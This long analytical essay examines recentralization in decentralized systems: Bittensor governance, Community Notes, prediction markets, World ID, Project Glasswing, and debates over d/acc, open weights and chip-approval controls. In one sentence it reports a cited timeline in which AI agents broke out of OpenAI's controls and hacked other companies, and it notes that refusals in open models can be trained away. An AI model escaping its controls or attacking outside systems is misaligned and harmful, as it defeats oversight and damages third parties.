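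Dare's most serious charge was that Steeves controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network, and Steeves did not answer it. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Triumvirate, a group of three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, can change the network's rules and software. Token holders have no vote on the chain, and an earlier senate of large stakeholders no longer exists. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* adds that only approved validators can produce blocks, and that privileged administrators can change which validators are approved. This doesn't prove that Steeves personally controls the keys, but one foundation holds all three, so the Nakamoto coefficient on this layer is 1, however widely the stake is spread.

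Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated in August, describes a replacement that was not yet running. The Triumvirate would still vote first, and two of its three members could advance a proposal. Up to 32 large validators and subnet owners would then have a day or two to object, and the proposal would pass unless at least 51% voted against it. This would let people outside the Triumvirate block a change and restore the vote large stakeholders lost with the senate. But a group of at most 20 chosen members would decide what to propose, and low turnout, which is normal in token votes, would favor the Triumvirate. Bittensor also plans to let stake determine who produces blocks within about a year.

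Covenant AI could leave with its skills and its published model, and Dare said its work would continue elsewhere. People who had bought its subnets' tokens could only sell them or hope for a new team. On the night of the announcement, Steeves promised to make ownership of a subnet depend on how long its owners commit their tokens. About three months later, a July release included "conviction-based subnet ownership", apparently the same idea (Bittensor, 2026). The change may well protect investors if another team leaves, but token holders had no vote on it.

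### The same few suppliers

Open models, training over the internet and Bittensor's subnets all rely on chips from a few designers. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips, counting Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the leading chips in all three families.

The chips themselves are spread across many places. Epoch AI notes that even the largest data centers hold less than 2% of the total. Like a downloaded model, a chip that has been sold normally keeps working without its maker's permission. But the makers decide who gets the next generation, and governments can pressure them. Buterin's proposed stopgap, chips that run only while three international bodies keep approving, would extend that power to chips already in use. The plan would be practical largely because so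 few companies make the chips, so it relies on this concentration.

Cloud services are easier to replace, but projects still tend to choose the same ones. Covenant-72B's participants shared updates by uploading them to storage rented from Cloudflare and downloading each other's from there, which is simpler and faster than connecting every machine to every other. If Cloudflare had closed those accounts, the run would have stopped until the team found another storage company, which might have taken days but probably would not have ended the project. Hugging Face is similarly replaceable as a host for finished models, since people who already have copies could upload them elsewhere.

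### How young this evidence is

So far, copies of models are widely spread, but a few companies supply the strongest new models, small teams direct the shared training runs, and one foundation can rewrite Bittensor's rules. The evidence of centralization is firmer than the evidence of decentralization, because documentation is enough to establish that three keys control a network, while a low HHI has to be tracked over time to see whether it lasts. Bitcoin had been running for about 13 years before its mining pools became sharply more concentrated. The download records end in August 2025 and the Bittensor stake records in February 2025. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both date from 2026, and no model trained over the internet has yet been valuable enough for anyone to try very hard to take control of it.

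## The defensive tools d/acc promotes, as they run today

Hardly anyone depends on a model trained over the internet yet, but some of the other technologies Buterin recommends are already in daily use. His 2025 essay *d/acc* lists Community Notes, prediction markets, zero-knowledge proofs in government ID, open-source vaccines and healthier indoor air as areas of progress. It also names formal verification as one of the technologies that make much better cybersecurity possible. These tools differ widely in how much their users depend on whoever runs them.

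### How Community Notes finds agreement

In Community Notes, volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. The system publishes notes that people who usually disagree find helpful. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street, explains that the algorithm infers each rater's position from patterns in past ratings.

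In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

rating = h + p × s,

where h is the note's general helpfulness, p is the rater's position and s is the note's slant. Only h counts toward publication. Suppose 300 raters have a position of −1 and 100 have +1. Note A pleases 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller, while note B pleases 65% of each. A wins a majority vote with 70% against 65%. But A's ratings fit h = 0.5 and s = −0.4, and B's fit h = 0.65 and s = 0, so the algorithm prefers B.

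X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can recompute the results. But only X can put a note under a post, and X decides who may contribute. Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes* quotes Buterin conceding that users who dislike the algorithm can't view the same posts through a different one. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, but each company controls its own.

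### Who rates the notes and who writes them

Rating is very unequal, but the group doing most of it is large. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people. About 20% of the raters, or 260,000 people, gave 80% of the ratings. When the researchers reran the published algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes disappeared. The most active raters were also more partisan than the rest.

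Nudo and colleagues call the system structurally unstable, which seems too strong when 97% of visible notes survived. They don't report what happens if they remove the same number of ratings at random, so some of the notes that didn't survive may have been close to the threshold already. They also describe the 10,000 raters removed in their largest test as about 0.007% of the total, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is 0.77%. Still, ten people affecting 3% of visible notes is a lot of influence for a system this size.

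A minority of contributors wrote most Community Notes even before X admitted AI writers. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the top 10% of contributors produced 58% of notes. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025, and they wrote 13.9% of the notes shown in the seven months to March 2026, according to R Street. By May, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3%. Indicator, a publication about online deception, described power at the time as passing to hobbyists and researchers.

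Most of those notes came from X itself. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, run by X's own team, that wrote 52% of visible notes in June. The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta and two colleagues put the share from the program's six accounts at 55% in September (DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*). If those accounts count as one party, the HHI of visible notes is at least 0.30 and the Nakamoto coefficient for writing is 1.

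X's engineers can reasonably argue that their program uses the same public interface as everyone else's and that human raters still decide what appears. Writing most of the notes therefore doesn't by itself let X publish any of them. But X has big advantages over outside writers. Its program drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get roughly 3,600 shown, which would be expensive for a volunteer, and outsiders have to pay X for access to posts that its engineers can read for free. Better writing doesn't seem to explain X's lead. When DiResta and her colleagues included the notes that X's program had deleted, about 9% of its notes succeeded, in line with other leading AI writers.

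Few outside AI writers remain to balance X's own. Of the 65 AI accounts that began the admission process, 19 were still active, and X ran some of those. Among posts with a visible note, 42% have only AI-written notes. If X stopped its program, many such posts would probably have no note until somebody replaced the program.

### What goes uncorrected

Requiring both sides to agree keeps either from taking over the system, but it also gives each something close to a veto. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Fact-checkers, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims. People and AI writers both submitted notes, but none got through the rating process.

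NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the 2026 midterm elections had no Community Note on X. Only 13 had one, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Together, these figures imply a sample of about 188 posts. NewsGuard chose the posts, so the percentage may not hold for election falsehoods in general. About 88% of all proposed notes lack enough ratings for a decision, so having AI write more notes won't help much unless more people rate them.

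Notes are useful when they appear. Miller and colleagues cite studies in which a note reduced reposts by 46% and 97% of the notes examined on Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Community Notes therefore defends well against falsehoods that both camps will recognize, but much less well during a bitter election.

### Prediction markets move to a company exchange

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, traders think the chance is roughly 60%. Buterin wrote in January 2025 that many of the largest prediction markets ran on blockchains and were gradually becoming more decentralized.

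Since then, Kalshi, a conventional exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has taken most of the business. It had 80.5% of the $19.46 billion traded in one week of September 2026, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). That total covers Kalshi and Polymarket's two venues, one for the US and one international (DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026)). If Polymarket's two venues are counted as one owner, the HHI is about 0.69. In October, Kalshi handled $98.15 billion and Polymarket US handled $14.77 billion (Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026)).

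Trading volume is a poor measure of how well these markets inform the public, because much of it is sports betting. Volume doubled between May and July, and Radde attributes most of that growth to sports (*Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026). People traded $2.7 billion on the 2026 US elections, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 ones (Radde, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, 2026).

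For the d/acc assumption, it matters more who chooses the questions and decides the answers. Polymarket can choose the questions even when trades settle on a blockchain. It withdrew a contract about a sexual-assault case at Cornell University after public objections, when people had already traded more than $450,000 on it (EconoTimes' *Polymarket Pulls Cornell Case Contract After Public Objections* (2026)). It also suspended trading on its international platform after an attack on 29 October 2026 and set up a $3.9 million refund program (EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says 95% of Attack-Hit Wallets Were Fully Refunded* (2026)). Both decisions may have been sensible, but a single company was able to make them.

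### The UMA vote on Ukraine's minerals

Kalshi decides the results of its own markets. Polymarket's international platform sends disputed results to UMA, a separate system. UMA's token holders vote on them as they would in a DAO, but the vote is on a question of fact.

Polymarket traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of March 2025. The market resolved to "yes" even though there was no agreement. ForkLog reports that one large token holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, 25% of the votes on the outcome. Polymarket admitted that the result was unexpected but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

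The large holder had only a quarter of the votes, so it needed other voters to reach a majority. If ForkLog's figures are right, people cast about 20 million votes, and holders of at least another 5 million tokens sided with the large holder. They may have had a financial reason, because UMA fines voters on the losing side. The fine should encourage honest voting when everyone expects the truth to win, but it also encourages people to follow a powerful voter. The motive for the vote is unclear. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* notes that nobody seems to have made a large profit from it.

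Larger markets have since been disputed. In June 2026, traders disagreed over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace with Iran in a $345 million market (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). A lawsuit the next month alleged that Polymarket's way of settling markets is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*). UMA's voters use the same tokens to decide a $7 million question and a $345 million one, so the incentive to corrupt a vote grows with the market, while the cost of buying votes may not.

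### Proving that someone is a person

Community Notes tries to keep out fake raters by requiring a phone number and an account at least six months old. Proof of personhood would go further by letting a service give each person exactly one account or vote. That would solve the problem Kwon and colleagues found with mining rewards.

World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, does this with a camera called the Orb:

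1. The Orb photographs a person's irises and converts them into a code.
2. World's system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled.
3. If the code is new, the person receives a World ID, which they keep on their phone.
4. To log in somewhere, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The website learns that an enrolled person is signing up for the first time, but not who it is.

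The proof hides users' identities from the website, but users still depend on whoever enrolled them. One company, Tools for Humanity, develops the Orb. World has published much of the design, but a buyer can't easily check that a finished device matches it. Buterin warned in 2023 that a back door in the hardware could let its maker create any number of fake identities. Governments can also stop enrollment in their own countries, as Spain's data protection authority did in March 2024.

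Government credentials don't rely on a single worldwide issuer. The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and the issuing state's digital signature. An app can read the chip and prove that the owner is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date. If every state issued documents to all its citizens, the HHI of issuers would be about 0.07, and India and China would account for most of that.

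That low figure is misleading, because most people can get a passport from only one government. That government can refuse or cancel their documents, and it could also issue documents to people who don't exist. A website that stops trusting one state can reject that state's documents and still accept the others, but if it stops trusting World, it has to reject every World ID. Passports also don't guarantee one account per person, since some people have two and many have none. A website that accepts both passports and World IDs depends less on either, but it lets some people register twice.

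### Software proofs that anyone can check

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A programmer might specify that no payment can leave an account without the owner's signature, then write a proof that the code guarantees this. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof.

Anyone can download an open-source checker, such as Lean, and run it on a published proof, so users don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, whether a stranger or an AI model. If Lean's maintainers stopped working on it, existing copies would still work and other people could maintain them. Apart from bugs in the checker, the main weakness is the specification. A proof that every payment needs a signature doesn't help if malware steals the signing key. Writing good specifications also takes skill, so even with free tools, some people will find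 it harder than others to produce verified software.

### Who may use the best flaw-finder

Access to the strongest AI models for finding security flaws has been much narrower. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model a gated research preview and charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations that met its conditions, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that the launch partners included twelve major technology companies and that the additional members are in more than 15 countries.

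Anthropic had a good reason to be selective, because an attacker can use the same model to find and exploit flaws. With early access, the selected organizations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about two months.

Most open-source maintainers received flaw reports instead of access to the model. Anthropic used the model to scan thousands of projects, and by 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 of them. Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of these flaws, or 6%, according to the dashboard that Openwall (2026) quotes. Maintainers had patched 75 of 530 disclosed flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical.

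In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found it strange that so few flaws had patches, and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. But the program was about seven weeks old, and Anthropic notes that the industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many maintainers still had time. The Cloud Security Alliance's estimate that maintainers had patched less than 1% of all discoveries is misleading, because it compares open-source patches with flaws that partners found in their own code.

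Small maintainers were nevertheless struggling. Projects on the list had received nearly six reports each on average, and many maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. Several told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Faster discovery helps volunteers less than it helps large companies, which can assign staff to this work.

When a maintainer does publish a fix, every user can install it, including people Anthropic would never have admitted to Glasswing. So the project's benefits are spread more widely than control of it, since Anthropic decided who could search with the model, which projects to scan and how much to publish. Schneier is right that outsiders can't check Anthropic's account properly. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would also help attackers, but Anthropic could avoid most of that danger by waiting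 until maintainers have had time to release fixes.

### Air filters and vaccine recipes

An air purifier does not depend on any of this. Its HEPA filter, a dense mat of fibers, catches nearly all fine particles. If a purifier delivers 300 cubic meters of clean air an hour in a 50-cubic-meter room and the air mixes well, the fraction of the original particles left after t hours is e^(−6t), or about 5% after half an hour. It works without anyone identifying the virus in the room, and whether or not the neighbors have a purifier.

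The owner of an air purifier still needs electricity and a new filter every so often. If the filter has an unusual shape, the purifier's maker can overcharge for replacements or stop selling them, while a purifier built around standard sizes can use any company's filters. Even then, many manufacturers may rely on the same few suppliers. Mask makers ran short of meltblown fabric in early 2020, and many air filters use the same material. A similar shortage would prevent people from buying new purifiers and filters in a crisis, but the purifiers already in homes would still work, and owners with spare filters could keep using them for months.

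Buterin's essay also describes a hypothetical pocket air tester that receives a software update to recognize a new virus. Unlike a purifier, the tester would keep depending on whoever publishes its updates, and a bad update could give thousands of people false reassurance on the same day.

Vaccines depend on even more people. Buterin hopes that any modern medical facility will be able to make one from open-source instructions within weeks of a new virus appearing. Nobody could withdraw a published recipe, and a country that a factory refused to supply could still try to make the vaccine itself. But its laboratories would need ingredients, trained staff and quality tests, and regulators would want evidence that the result was safe. Buterin accepted in 2025 that the leading vaccine projects were proprietary, so for now open-source vaccines are more a goal of d/acc than an example of it working.

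The table compares who controls these tools. For vaccines it describes the arrangement Buterin wants.

| Tool | Who builds it | Who runs it | Who updates it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | X | X, with volunteer raters | X | X |
| Kalshi | Kalshi | Kalshi | Kalshi | Kalshi or US authorities |
| Polymarket's international platform | Polymarket, with UMA for disputes | Polymarket and UMA's voters | Polymarket and UMA | Polymarket can suspend trading |
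| World ID | Tools for Humanity | World and the Orbs' operators | Tools for Humanity | World; governments can stop local enrollment |
| Zero-knowledge proof from a passport | App developers, using state documents | The holder's phone | App developers; the state renews the passport | The issuing state, for its own citizens |
| Open-source proof checker | Its maintainers | Anyone with a copy | Its maintainers, or anyone who forks it | Nobody, for existing copies |
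| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Anthropic and its chosen partners | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Air purifier | Many manufacturers | Its owner | Its owner, by replacing the filter | Its owner; suppliers can withhold new filters |
| Open-source vaccine | Researchers who publish the recipe | Local laboratories and clinics | Anyone with the expertise | Regulators, or suppliers of key ingredients |

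## The argument from this record to AI defense, and the replies

A critic of d/acc can turn the history of blockchains, email and social networks into a short argument about AI:

1. Systems that are decentralized by design tend to recentralize in layers where scale, convenience or expertise pays.
2. AI defense has layers like that.
3. So d/acc cannot rely on design alone to keep power over AI defense spread out.

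Even if the argument is right, people might still keep power spread out by other means, such as law or constant effort. The argument also does not imply that a single protector would do better.

Good evidence supports the first premise. On Ethereum, trading skill led to three builders assembling most blocks, and in email, spam filtering favored large providers. But the premise describes a tendency that some systems have escaped. Podcasting is still fairly open, and a majority on Solana takes dozens of block producers.

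The second premise holds for some tools and not others. Expertise and computing power give people an advantage in searching for software flaws, but not in using an air purifier. Wei Dai, who described a forerunner of Bitcoin in 1998, writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that the economics of human-level AI may favor concentrated power and "defy any good solutions". If he is right, the second premise holds for every defense that needs strong AI.

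### Critics of decentralization and critics of d/acc

The best-known critics who defend something like the first premise write about decentralization in general. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who edited Buterin's essay collection *Proof of Stake*, argued in 2019 that talk of decentralization distracts from where power is concentrating. The law professor Hilary Allen argues that decentralized finance still depends on intermediaries. According to *d/acc*, the objection to d/acc itself that Buterin found most compelling was that society may not have time to build all these defenses first. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, society would also have to slow down the dangerous technology.

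David Rosenthal's contribution is the most useful here because he helped build a defensive system that had no token. In the late 1990s, he and Vicky Reich started LOCKSS to protect academic journals from loss and tampering. Each library would keep copies of the journals it subscribed to, and the libraries' computers would compare fingerprints of the files, vote on which version was correct, and repair damaged copies from good ones.

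DSHR's Blog describes how control gathered at Stanford University anyway. Rosenthal kept the protocol simple so that other teams could write their own versions, but the rest of the system was complicated and no other team wrote one. Libraries had few programmers to spare, so Stanford wrote most of the code. A new computer joined by contacting one whose address it already had, which in practice was Stanford's. Grants could not fund the project forever, so it began charging its users, which meant controlling who joined. The largest publishers never accepted the open version and eventually paid for a closed one run by about a dozen major libraries.

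The social scientist Seth Frey argues in *Why decentralization is always ripe for co-optation* that a tool open to everyone is also open to people who already have power, so its effect depends on whom it helps faster. His evidence is that American basketball leagues have spent a century changing their rules to keep teams evenly matched, but results have become more predictable. If team A beats team B and B beats C, A is now more likely to beat C than it used to be. Frey concludes that a system has to counter accumulation actively and repeatedly, as taxes do.

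Basketball is a loose analogy, and games could also become more predictable because less is left to luck. Frey's question is still a good one for d/acc. A purifier helps a tenant about as much as it helps a billionaire, but a model that finds flaws helps a company far more if it has a hundred engineers free to fix them.

### Copies instead of equal shares

A supporter of d/acc can reply that defense needs many independent copies, and that it hardly matters if anyone has a large share. If one manufacturer sold 60% of the world's air purifiers, every purifier would still clean its own room. LOCKSS partly supports this reply, since a journal held by a dozen libraries is much safer than a journal held by one, whoever writes the software.

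The difficulty is that systems running the same software are not independent. Suppose ten libraries each have a 10% chance of losing a file, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten lose it is one in ten billion. Now suppose they all run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that destroys every copy. The chance of total loss is about 1%, and adding an eleventh library would not reduce it. Splitting the libraries between two separately written programs, each with the same chance of such a flaw, would cut the risk to about one in ten thousand.

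Ethereum had a mild version of this problem in January 2024. Bugs in two of its less popular execution clients, Nethermind and Besu, took about 8% and 5% of validators offline on separate occasions, and the chain kept running. At the time about 85% of validators ran Geth, so a similar bug in Geth would have been far worse. For any defense that runs on software, the number of separately written programs is therefore a better guide to safety than the number of copies. LOCKSS had one such program, though its designers wanted more.

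### What to compare a decentralized system with

Another reply is that critics should compare decentralized systems with the centralized systems people would otherwise use, not with an ideal. Tornado Cash lost most of its users to sanctions, but Blender.io, a company that offered a similar service, shut down completely. Buterin makes this kind of comparison for Lido, which held about 24% of staked ether when he wrote. He says people worry much less about Lido than they would about any other entity with that share, because dozens of operators run its validators and the people whose ether it stakes can veto its DAO's decisions.

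This reply is a sound answer to any critic who treats every sign of concentration as evidence against decentralization. But it doesn't show that design is enough, because a system can be better than a monopoly and still leave a few people in control. The comparison can also favor centralized systems. Regulators supervise Kalshi because it is openly a company, whereas three keys belonging to one foundation can change Bittensor's rules, and Bittensor's token holders have no vote. Schneider worries that people who believe a system is decentralized may not ask for the checks they would demand of a company.

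Another reply is that crypto attracts speculators, who have little to gain from hoarding air filters. Tokens do seem to worsen concentration. Rosenthal argues that an open network has to pay its participants for the cost of keeping attackers out, and that the participants with the lowest costs keep the most of that payment. But email and LOCKSS concentrated without tokens, so removing speculation is not enough to prevent it. Air filters are safer from recentralization mainly because they work without anyone having to keep a shared service running.

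### Buterin's case for forcing technology to spread

Buterin has come to accept much of the first premise. In *Balance of Power* (2025), he argues that two things used to keep the largest companies and governments from taking over. Large organizations were clumsy because of distance, internal quarrels and the difficulty of communicating. Knowledge also leaked out of them as employees changed jobs and competitors took products apart to see how they worked. He thinks automation has weakened the first restraint by letting a few people run something worldwide. He thinks products that people can use but not inspect or modify have weakened the second, so control does not spread even though ideas may spread faster than before.

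In his example, one party starts with twice another's resources and, under increasing returns, might have 2.02 times as much a year later. If the ratio kept growing by 1% a year, it would take about 160 years to reach ten, but increasing returns make it grow faster as the lead widens. Copying narrows the lead, and at the start it only has to close about 2% of the gap each year to hold the ratio at two. So fairly small changes in the rate of copying can decide whether a lead grows or shrinks.

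Buterin therefore wants governments and programmers to deliberately spread technology. He points to the European Union's rule that devices use a common charging port, and to bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also likes copyleft licenses, which let anyone modify a program as long as the modified versions they distribute stay open too, and he suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are. Where companies won't cooperate, he favors what the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a platform without its owner's permission, such as an alternative app for reading X.

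Some of these would have helped in past cases. A duty to connect with other servers could have stopped Google from cutting its chat users off from the rest of XMPP. But such a duty has limits, since email servers already have to understand one another and Google and Microsoft still dominate business email. Standard copyleft licenses also have a gap that matters for AI, because a company that only runs a modified program on its own servers usually doesn't have to publish it. And no license gives people the chips to train the next model. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), a machine-written digest of a reading group's discussion, reports that members raised a similar doubt about applying "software thinking" to physical things.

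Funding is another problem. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". LOCKSS became a closed membership for this reason. He wants new ways of funding projects that benefit everyone, and concedes that an earlier one, quadratic funding, tends to become a popularity contest. In his latest scheme, jurors answer small questions about which of two projects contributed more to a result. Competing AI models then fill in the many remaining comparisons, and the final answer is the mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This could work well, though somebody would still have to choose the jurors.

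He presents d/acc as a complement to this policy. The more parties have powerful technology, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to cause a catastrophe, and open defenses are supposed to make that risk tolerable. Spreading technology is safe only if defense keeps up, and it has to keep spreading or a few parties will control the defenses. Most of the strongest measures need a powerful government to enforce them, and big government is one of the three forces he warns about in the essay.

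### Where AI defense differs from crypto

Crypto may be a poor guide to AI because AI changes so much faster. Bitcoin's pools took about 13 years to become sharply more concentrated. In the timeline that Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Anthropic's Mythos model reached the hacking ability of a nation-state by March 2026, and AI agents broke out of OpenAI's controls in May and were hacking other companies by July. All three writers want AI development to stop, so they have reason to pick alarming events, but the dates still show how fast AI is changing. Such speed could let a small lead turn into lasting control before anyone reacts, or it could make each leader's position short-lived. It clearly weakens remedies that rely on people leaving. Bitcoin's miners needed months to push GHash.io into decline, and an AI defense that takes months to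 replace may be useless before the replacement is ready.

The harm from a single failure differs even more. A payment on Ethereum gets through if one block producer in ten will take it, whereas one bad participant with a dangerous enough technology can cause a catastrophe. If three developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the total risk is about 0.3%. With a thousand such developers, it is 63%. Defenses that stop 99% of attempts would reduce that to about 1%, which is still higher than the risk from three developers with no defenses. This calculation leaves out what the three might do with their power over everyone else, which Buterin considers a large part of the danger.

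Such a failure is also irreversible. Sui's validators returned $162 million in stolen funds and Cronos discarded two hours of transactions, but nobody can reverse the harm from a pandemic in this way.

Defenses against AI also need updating, which is hardest for small operators. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, US security agencies and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, were urging a rapid switch to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. A company that runs a service for a billion people can make most of that switch for them, while independent operators have to do it one by one. If half of the operators who haven't yet updated do so each month, 1,250 out of 10,000 are still exposed after three months. A central operator could finish in a day, although a faulty update would reach everyone just as quickly.

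To pay for this work, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give owners a reason to keep their systems secure, but a hospital would probably respond by renting its computers from a large cloud company that could carry the risk. The rule could therefore easily concentrate defense in such companies.

### The case for letting careful developers lead

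These differences lead some people to think that some concentration makes AI safer. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that precautions such as closer monitoring or a delayed release cost money, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. A company in the AI industry sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Mowshowitz, who is usually much more worried than Decker, also thinks AI's unforeseen abilities could be more terrifying without the large lead that closed American models have.

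The blogger Scott Alexander made the most discussed version of this case in autumn 2026, in a post called "Against SURA". SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the view that developers who fear AI should stop building it even if their competitors carry on, and that their employees should quit and tell the public why. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a worldwide pause, but he doubts it will happen. He thinks a large part of humanity's chances depends on what happens without a pause, which he calls Plan C, and that Plan C will go worse if the people who care most about safety have all left the leading companies by then.

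Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, understands Plan C as a race with a pause near the end. The safety-minded companies widen their lead until AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, then agree among themselves to pause while they make one system safe. They release it just before less careful competitors catch up. Buterin uses one of Scott Alexander's own ideas against this plan. Alexander once praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that racing to build the strongest AI also works equally well for anyone. He thinks AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from wanting a large coalition to trusting a small one.

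He also argues that the plan stops working once several companies adopt it, because each would see the others' speed as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). A company six months ahead of its careless competitors but only one month ahead of another careful one has one month to spend on safety, unless the two careful companies trust each other. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he says that a failed bargain still doesn't oblige the better side to surrender, any more than the evil of war obliges Ukraine to lay down its arms. Pace prefers the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterward.

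Which comparison fits depends mostly on how much safer the careful company's AI would be. If its superintelligence would probably turn out well and a competitor's would not, Alexander's comparison is reasonable. If both would probably end in disaster, the company is adding to the danger it says it is fighting. Crypto's history can't settle that, but it offers some evidence on whether people with power keep promises to restrain themselves. Steemit had promised not to vote with its tokens, but it broke that promise under its new owner. GHash.io kept its promise to stay below half of Bitcoin's mining for five months. But Ethereum's validators never used a majority to shut out Tornado Cash. The record is mixed, and the stakes were far lower than they would be with superintelligence.

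There are also options between stopping for good and racing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody else follows. He also disputes Alexander's claim that companies would agree more easily to a conditional pause than to an outright one. He argues that a conditional promise would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they seldom do. Irving's plan seems better than either extreme, because the company would lose only some of its lead if the attempt failed.

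### Open models and divided models

Buterin's proposals combine open models and widely shared defensive tools with cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He sympathizes with companies that publish open-weight models because they make other countries less dependent on a few American firms. He also doubts that those firms' plans for sharing the gains from AI would give people abroad an enforceable claim to those gains.

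Restricting open models is already politically contested. In July 2026 Anthropic said it had never advocated banning them, but that safety testing should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls that a ban in all but name. Whether it would amount to a ban depends on the test. A developer can make an open model refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. A test that accounts for this retraining would probably keep developers from publishing the strongest open models, while a test of the original version alone would miss much of the risk.

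Buterin also suggests a "transparent sandbox", in which different countries would each physically hold part of a model's weights. This is nearly the opposite of open access, since nobody would have a complete copy. The two proposals make more sense as answers to different levels of danger, and part of his essay describes what he would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights.

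Pluralis Research already trains models that no single machine holds in full. Running such a model across continents would be slow. If its layers sat in three countries with 80 milliseconds between each, every token (a word or part of a word) would spend about a quarter of a second in transit, and a 500-token reply would take two minutes. This is more a nuisance than an obstacle, because the model could serve many users at once. Who holds the parts matters more, because any one of three holders could switch the model off, and all three together could do whatever they liked with it.

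Neither proposal spreads the ability to make frontier models. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* quotes an argument that checks on how people use AI cannot change this. But if many separate institutions each set conditions for using AI in their own field, developers have to satisfy all of them instead of winning over one regulator. That is a more modest goal than d/acc's, and probably easier to reach.

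### Three signatures a week

Buterin's 2025 plan for AI chips that need weekly approval from three international bodies goes furthest toward central control. He wants at least one of the bodies to have no ties to any military. One refusal would stop the chips, so by the logic of the Nakamoto coefficient, a shutdown takes only one party, while keeping the chips running takes all three. Both numbers are as small as any in the history of blockchains, though here Buterin chose them as part of the design.

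Buterin has a fair defense, since each signature would cover every chip and the three bodies could not exempt their allies. He contrasts his plan with the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. A power only to stop everyone is much harder to abuse than a power to build what others can't.

Requiring all three signatures also makes accidental shutdowns likely. If each body has a 1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, because of a cyberattack or a strike, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a year is about 79%. Requiring any two of the three would cut this to about 1.5%, but two bodies could then overrule the third. Each body with a veto could also use it as a bargaining tool. After Arbitrum's security council showed that it could move stolen ether, creditors went to court to claim the money.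 Governments would surely put far more pressure on three organizations that could halt the AI industry.

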